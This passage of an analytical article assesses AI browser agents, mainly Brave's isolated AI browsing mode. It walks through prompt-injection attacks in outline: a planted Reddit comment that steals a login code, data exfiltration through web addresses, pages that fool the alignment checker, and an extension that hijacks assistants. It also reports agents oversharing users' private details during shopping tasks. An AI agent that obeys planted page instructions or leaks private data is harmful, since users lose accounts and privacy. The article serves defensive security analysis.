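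Neither Brave nor Trail of Bits measured how often attacks succeed or how often anyone attempts them outside tests. Their demonstrations prove that an attack was possible on a particular browser version, which is enough to justify a fix but doesn't show how likely a user is to lose an account.

In 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Most of what it found was fairly harmless. Some site owners were playing pranks, some were trying to make AI assistants recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, mostly crude ones, and saw no sign that attackers were widely using the methods researchers published in 2025. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves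 out most social media, so the search covered few places like the Reddit thread in Brave's first attack.

Perplexity has since studied planted instructions that a working browser agent encountered on live websites. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on seven AI models acting as agents. Unchanged, the instructions succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then had other AI models rewrite each failed instruction based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant.

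Most of those successes only altered the agent's answer. When the attack had to change something, such as a file or a message, it succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% of the time against Kimi K2. The tests used models in a sandbox rather than Comet itself, so a finished browser with extra defences might do better. But an attacker can install the same browser and keep rewriting the text in private until the attack works.

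## Should an AI agent browse for the user, and within what limits?

Brave, Google and OpenAI all accept that planted instructions will sometimes fool a browser agent, and Perplexity's researchers found that a persistent attacker often succeeds. All four companies have released agents anyway. They differ mainly over how much of the user's browser the agent can reach. Some critics think people shouldn't use these products at all.

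### The case against

Simon Willison's objection applies to both Leo and Comet. Brave's first post about Comet recommended that browsers separate the user's instructions from the page's content when sending both to a model. Willison replied in August 2025 that people had been discussing this problem for nearly three years and nobody had shown a convincing way to do it, because the model receives everything as one stream of text. He expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to prove "fatally flawed" and thought Brave was open to the same criticism because it was building its own agent. After Brave's October disclosures, he remained "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a category.

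The research firm Gartner gave similar advice, telling businesses to block AI browsers, according to Thurrott's *Brave Makes New AI Browsing Mode Available for Early Testing*. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products early that year and recommended that people avoid them for now. In ChatGPT Atlas's agent mode, they got a malicious page to steal text from another site embedded in it, and an embedded frame (such as an advertisement) to steal text from the page around it. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include an end-to-end prompt injection attack.

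Willison sees one credible approach, a research system called CaMeL from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026) explains that one model plans the task from the user's request alone, while another, which has no tools, reads the untrusted pages. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks any action that would send it somewhere forbidden. This approach is hard to apply to browsing because an agent often has to read a page before deciding what to do next.

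Willison wrote both posts before Brave released AI browsing. The objection still applies to the model that does the browsing, because a web page can fool it. But Brave's design is mostly meant to limit what a fooled model can do, and the posts don't address that.

### Google, OpenAI and Perplexity

Google lets its agent work in the user's normal browser, with the user's logins. Parker calls prompt injection an "open challenge" in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) and says Google wants to make attacks difficult and costly. Google trains its Gemini model on known attacks and scans each page for planted instructions while the agent works. A separate model vets each action, and the browser restricts which sites the agent can use. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to ask before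 the agent buys something or sends a message. Google offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious flaws.

Google began rolling out this ability, called auto browse, in January 2026. By May, Google (2026) was promoting it as one of Chrome's main new features.

According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, OpenAI has acknowledged that training a model can't give perfect protection. Atlas lets users choose whether its agent can use their logged-in sessions. Perplexity's security lead helped develop BrowseSafe, which combines defences in the model with changes to the surrounding software. A later Perplexity study by Chen and colleagues showed that prompt injection remains unsolved.

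These companies can reasonably argue that an agent is much more useful with the user's logins, and that people already accept some risk when they bank or shop online. However, the text that fools an agent may be invisible, so users may not be able to learn to spot it as they can a suspicious email.

### How Brave limits its agent

Brave agrees with much of Willison's diagnosis. In its announcement of AI browsing, Brave calls agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" and says it would be naive to rely on telling a model not to do bad things. It wants protection against both malicious websites and a model that misreads the user's request.

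AI browsing moved from Nightly to all of Brave's release channels in May 2026. It is still an early test, and users have to turn on an experimental setting (a flag) before they can start it from Leo. TechRadar listed it among Leo's features in July, with little indication in its verdict that it was still a test. Brave doesn't appear to have taken it out of testing since.

When the user enables AI browsing, Brave creates an isolated profile. Cookies, logins and stored site data from the user's normal profile don't carry over, so the agent isn't signed in to any sites at first. The agent can't open Brave's settings, the Chrome Web Store, pages without HTTPS encryption, or sites that the Safe Browsing service has flagged as dangerous.

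A second model, the alignment checker, also reviews the agent's work. It receives Brave's instructions, the user's request and the agent's response, but not the raw web page. If the proposed action doesn't match the request, Brave warns the user and asks for permission.

The agent works in open tabs, where the user can watch and pause it, and it can't delete its own session logs. Brave pays double its usual rewards for reports of security flaws in the mode.

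Brave names Claude Sonnet as an example of the models it uses, because Anthropic trains it to resist prompt injection. Chen and colleagues' results support that choice. Attacks that had to change something succeeded 8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 29% against GPT-5.5, 59% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 84% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Brave doesn't say which version of Sonnet its agent uses.

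Leo's encrypted chat probably doesn't cover AI browsing, since it works only with GLM 5.3 Flash and Brave hasn't announced it for the agent. Users also can't connect the agent to a local model yet, according to Brave's help page, which predates the May release. The safest assumption is therefore that only Brave's no-logging policy protects the pages the agent reads.

### The Comet attack in an isolated profile

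Nobody appears to have published a test of Brave's original Comet attack on AI browsing. What follows is reasoning from the published design.

Suppose a user starts AI browsing and asks the agent to summarise the Reddit thread that contains the attacker's comment. The table covers the worst case, in which the comment fools the agent and the alignment checker misses it.

| Step | New isolated profile | After the user logs in to Gmail there |
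|---|---|---|
| Read the planted comment | Works | Works |
| Get the user's address from their Perplexity account | Fails, since the agent isn't logged in | Fails, but the agent can find the address in Gmail |
| Ask Perplexity for a login code | Fails without the address | Works |
| Read the code in Gmail | Fails, since the agent isn't logged in | Works |
| Post the address and code on Reddit | Fails, since the agent isn't logged in | Fails, but the agent can send them to the attacker's own site |

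In the new profile, the attack fails even though both models have made a mistake, because the agent has no logged-in account to open. This is the best argument for Brave's design.

Logging in to Gmail removes most of this protection. The attacker would have to rewrite the comment slightly to replace its last step, but that is easy. In their attack on Fellou, Chaikin and Sahib had the agent put the title of the user's latest email into a web address on a site they controlled. The agent could send a login code the same way. The user would then depend on the agent's training, the alignment checker and their own attention.

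Email is an especially bad account to add because many other services send login codes and password resets there. Brave also keeps the isolated profile after the user closes the window, so someone who signs in to Gmail on Monday to find a receipt could still be signed in on Thursday when the agent reads Reddit.

The attack should also fail if the user only asks ordinary Leo for a summary. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that ordinary Leo could read pages as the logged-in user saw them but didn't type into a page, even when asked. The agent can act on pages, but it starts in an isolated profile without access to private ones. Signing in to email in that profile lets the agent both read private messages and act on them.

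### Does isolation leave the agent useful?

Trail of Bits recommends isolation as a short-term fix for agentic browsers but says it removes much of the convenience that makes them attractive. Asking users to log in again when a task requires it restores some of that convenience but takes extra effort.

Isolating an agent from the user's logged-in accounts limits some tasks more than others. Brave suggests using its agent to compare products, look for discount codes, check claims against several sources and fill shopping carts. Most of this works without an account. But an isolated agent can't find an invoice in the user's inbox or move a meeting in their calendar unless the user signs in first.

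That would still be a useful tool for many people. Someone who needs the agent to use an account could sign in only to that shop or library, then clear the profile. This limits the damage to one account, which is much better than exposing everything in the user's main browser.

Isolation doesn't stop every attack, though. Trail of Bits demonstrated several on agentic browsers, which it didn't name because the companies had declined to coordinate disclosure. In one, a malicious page contained a login link for the attacker's account. When the user asked for a summary, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to that account, where the user might enter private information. A fresh profile would not prevent this, since the attacker supplies the login.

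In another attack, the attacker put instructions in an Instagram direct message. When the user asked for a summary of their messages, the agent followed those instructions and leaked contact names or snippets of other conversations. The same attack could work in Brave's isolated profile if the user signed in to Instagram there, because the private data and the planted text are on the same site.

### Can a page fool the alignment checker?

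Brave admits that an attacker can mislead the checker. The checker doesn't read the web page, but it reads the response of an agent that has. An attacker can therefore write instructions on the page that make the agent describe a harmful action in innocent terms. For example, the agent might report that it has to open the user's account page to confirm their language before writing the summary.

Chrome's equivalent, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about the proposed action. This gives an attacker less opportunity to influence the critic, although Parker acknowledges that it also leaves the critic with less context. The critic can veto an action and make the agent plan again, whereas Brave asks the user to decide, and a user who sees a plausible explanation might well click "allow".

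A second model that checks the agent's actions helps most if it catches the agent's mistakes. Suppose an attack gets the agent to attempt a harmful action 8% of the time, and the checker misses 10% of harmful actions. If the two fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If the checker tends to miss the same attacks that work on the agent, the figure could be close to 8%. Chen and colleagues give some reason to worry about shared failures. They developed attacks separately for each of seven models, and 28% of the tasks ended in a successful attack on all seven.

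The checker would miss some attacks because the agent's action would still match the user's request. For example, Zendel and colleagues planted fake reviews to influence a recommendation that the user had asked for.

Watching the agent may not help much either. Many attacks disrupt the user's task, which gives the user a chance to notice, but *WebTrap* (2026) describes one that takes over an agent partway through a task and still lets it finish what the user wanted. The defences tested against this attack reduced its success only by making the agent much less usable.

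### Who decides which sites the agent may use?

Brave decided against asking for permission each time the agent tries to use a new site, because frequent prompts with little information teach people to ignore warnings. The browser asks only when the checker finds a problem, though Brave says it may reconsider after hearing from users and researchers. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also cite earlier research in which people overlooked warnings and grew tired of permission requests.

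That is a good argument against constant prompts, but a browser can limit an agent's access without them. In Chrome's design, a separate component determines which sites are relevant to the task, without seeing untrusted page content. If a user wants the ingredients for a recipe, the agent might be allowed to read the recipe site and to read and use a grocery site. If a comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open Gmail, the component should block access because Gmail isn't relevant to the task. Chrome also limits the web addresses that the model writes itself to known public ones, which should prevent attackers from hiding stolen data in an address.

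Parker says Chrome's first version kept a single list of sites that the agent could both read and use, without the separate read-only list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say Google hasn't explained how the component judges relevance or how well it resists malicious input.

Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Once the agent has read one site, it can send requests only to that site. If the conversation contains material from several sites, it can't send any requests. This would have stopped the Comet attack, but it would also prevent an agent from reading a recipe and then visiting a shop, or comparing prices at three retailers.

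Chrome's approach of limiting the agent to relevant sites would complement Brave's isolated profile. If the user had signed in to Gmail for an earlier task, the limit could keep the agent out of Gmail while it summarised content on Reddit. Brave could also ask a question when the user signs in to an account, such as whether the agent may use it again after the current task. People would rarely see that prompt, so they would be more likely to read it.

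Brave may soon have to make similar decisions about WebMCP, the direct connection between Leo and websites that Cubbins reported Brave was testing. WebMCP lets a website offer an agent specific tools, so the agent doesn't have to find the right buttons. A hotel's site, for example, might provide a booking tool that takes the dates and number of guests. Cloudflare (2026) explains that some of these tools pause for the user's confirmation before a sensitive action. OpenAI added WebMCP to the browser in its ChatGPT desktop app in August 2026, according to nekuda's *ChatGPT Now Supports WebMCP* (2026).

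WebMCP could make an agent's actions easier for an alignment checker to assess, because a request to book two nights for two guests is clearer than a series of clicks. But the website writes the tools, so a dishonest site could describe a tool misleadingly. The browser is supposed to check the site, so it shouldn't rely on the site to ask for confirmation.

### When the agent simply says too much

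An agent can expose private information even without an attacker. Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues studied this with researchers from Brave in *SPILLage* (2026). They wrote 180 shopping tasks for Amazon and eBay, each combining a request with personal details they considered irrelevant to it. In one task, a person with diabetes wants cheap glucose test strips and also mentions a divorce. The agent might reveal the divorce by typing it into the search box or by clicking on products for single mothers.

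The researchers ran each task with two open-source agent frameworks and three OpenAI models, for a total of 1,080 runs, and had another model look for disclosures. Every combination overshared. With GPT-4o on Amazon, the Browser-Use framework revealed irrelevant details through clicks and other actions 905 times and through typed text 182 times. A filter that checks only what an agent types would miss most of those disclosures. On eBay, however, the same agent revealed more through typing (58 times) than through actions (28 times).

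These counts probably overstate the harm. The researchers treated a wish for test strips with Bluetooth as irrelevant, even when the user had said they really wanted it, so they counted an agent that searched for Bluetooth strips as "oversharing". The models tested are also old by late 2026.

Telling the agent to ignore irrelevant information seemed to make oversharing worse. In a small test with 13 invented shoppers, the oversharing rate rose from 59% to 86%. Removing that information beforehand worked much better, and Browser-Use's success rate rose from about 73% to 99%. Brave's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web* concludes that privacy and usefulness reinforce each other. That may be too general, because some of the deleted details, such as a taste for premium brands, conflicted with the request for something cheap.

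The researchers also tried ten prompts by hand on commercial products. They detected no oversharing by Brave's AI browsing or ChatGPT Atlas, but Comet pasted a whole forwarded email, including a history of childhood abuse, into the search box of a therapist directory. The result is encouraging for Brave, but the test was small and Brave's own staff helped run it.

Brave's isolated profile offers little protection here, since the user gives the agent these details directly. On its help page, Brave also suggests turning on Leo's Memories so that the agent can use the user's preferences, but this gives the agent more to reveal. The safest approach is to tell the agent only what the task requires.

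### Taking over the agent without fooling it

Defences against prompt injection are designed for attackers who have to trick a model into following their instructions. In September 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that an attacker could take control without doing so. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes how a single browser extension could take over the AI features of those four browsers and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome.

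In each product, the part that acts inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. The attacker's extension inserted code into that page and sent commands as if it were the vendor. It needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. In Comet, the attacker could control the agent, read files on the user's computer and see their browsing history. In Chrome, the attacker could read files and turn on the camera and microphone, but couldn't control the agent.

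The user already had to have the malicious extension installed, and the researchers reported no real attacks. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. Forever Security earned about $20,000 in rewards across the five products.

The demonstration didn't include Brave, so it's unknown whether Brave would have resisted. Two features of its design may help. Leo's full-page chat opens at an internal browser address, where extensions normally can't alter the page, and a new Chromium profile normally starts without the extensions from the user's other profiles. An outside test of AI browsing should check both features and try the Comet attack before and after the user signs in to email.
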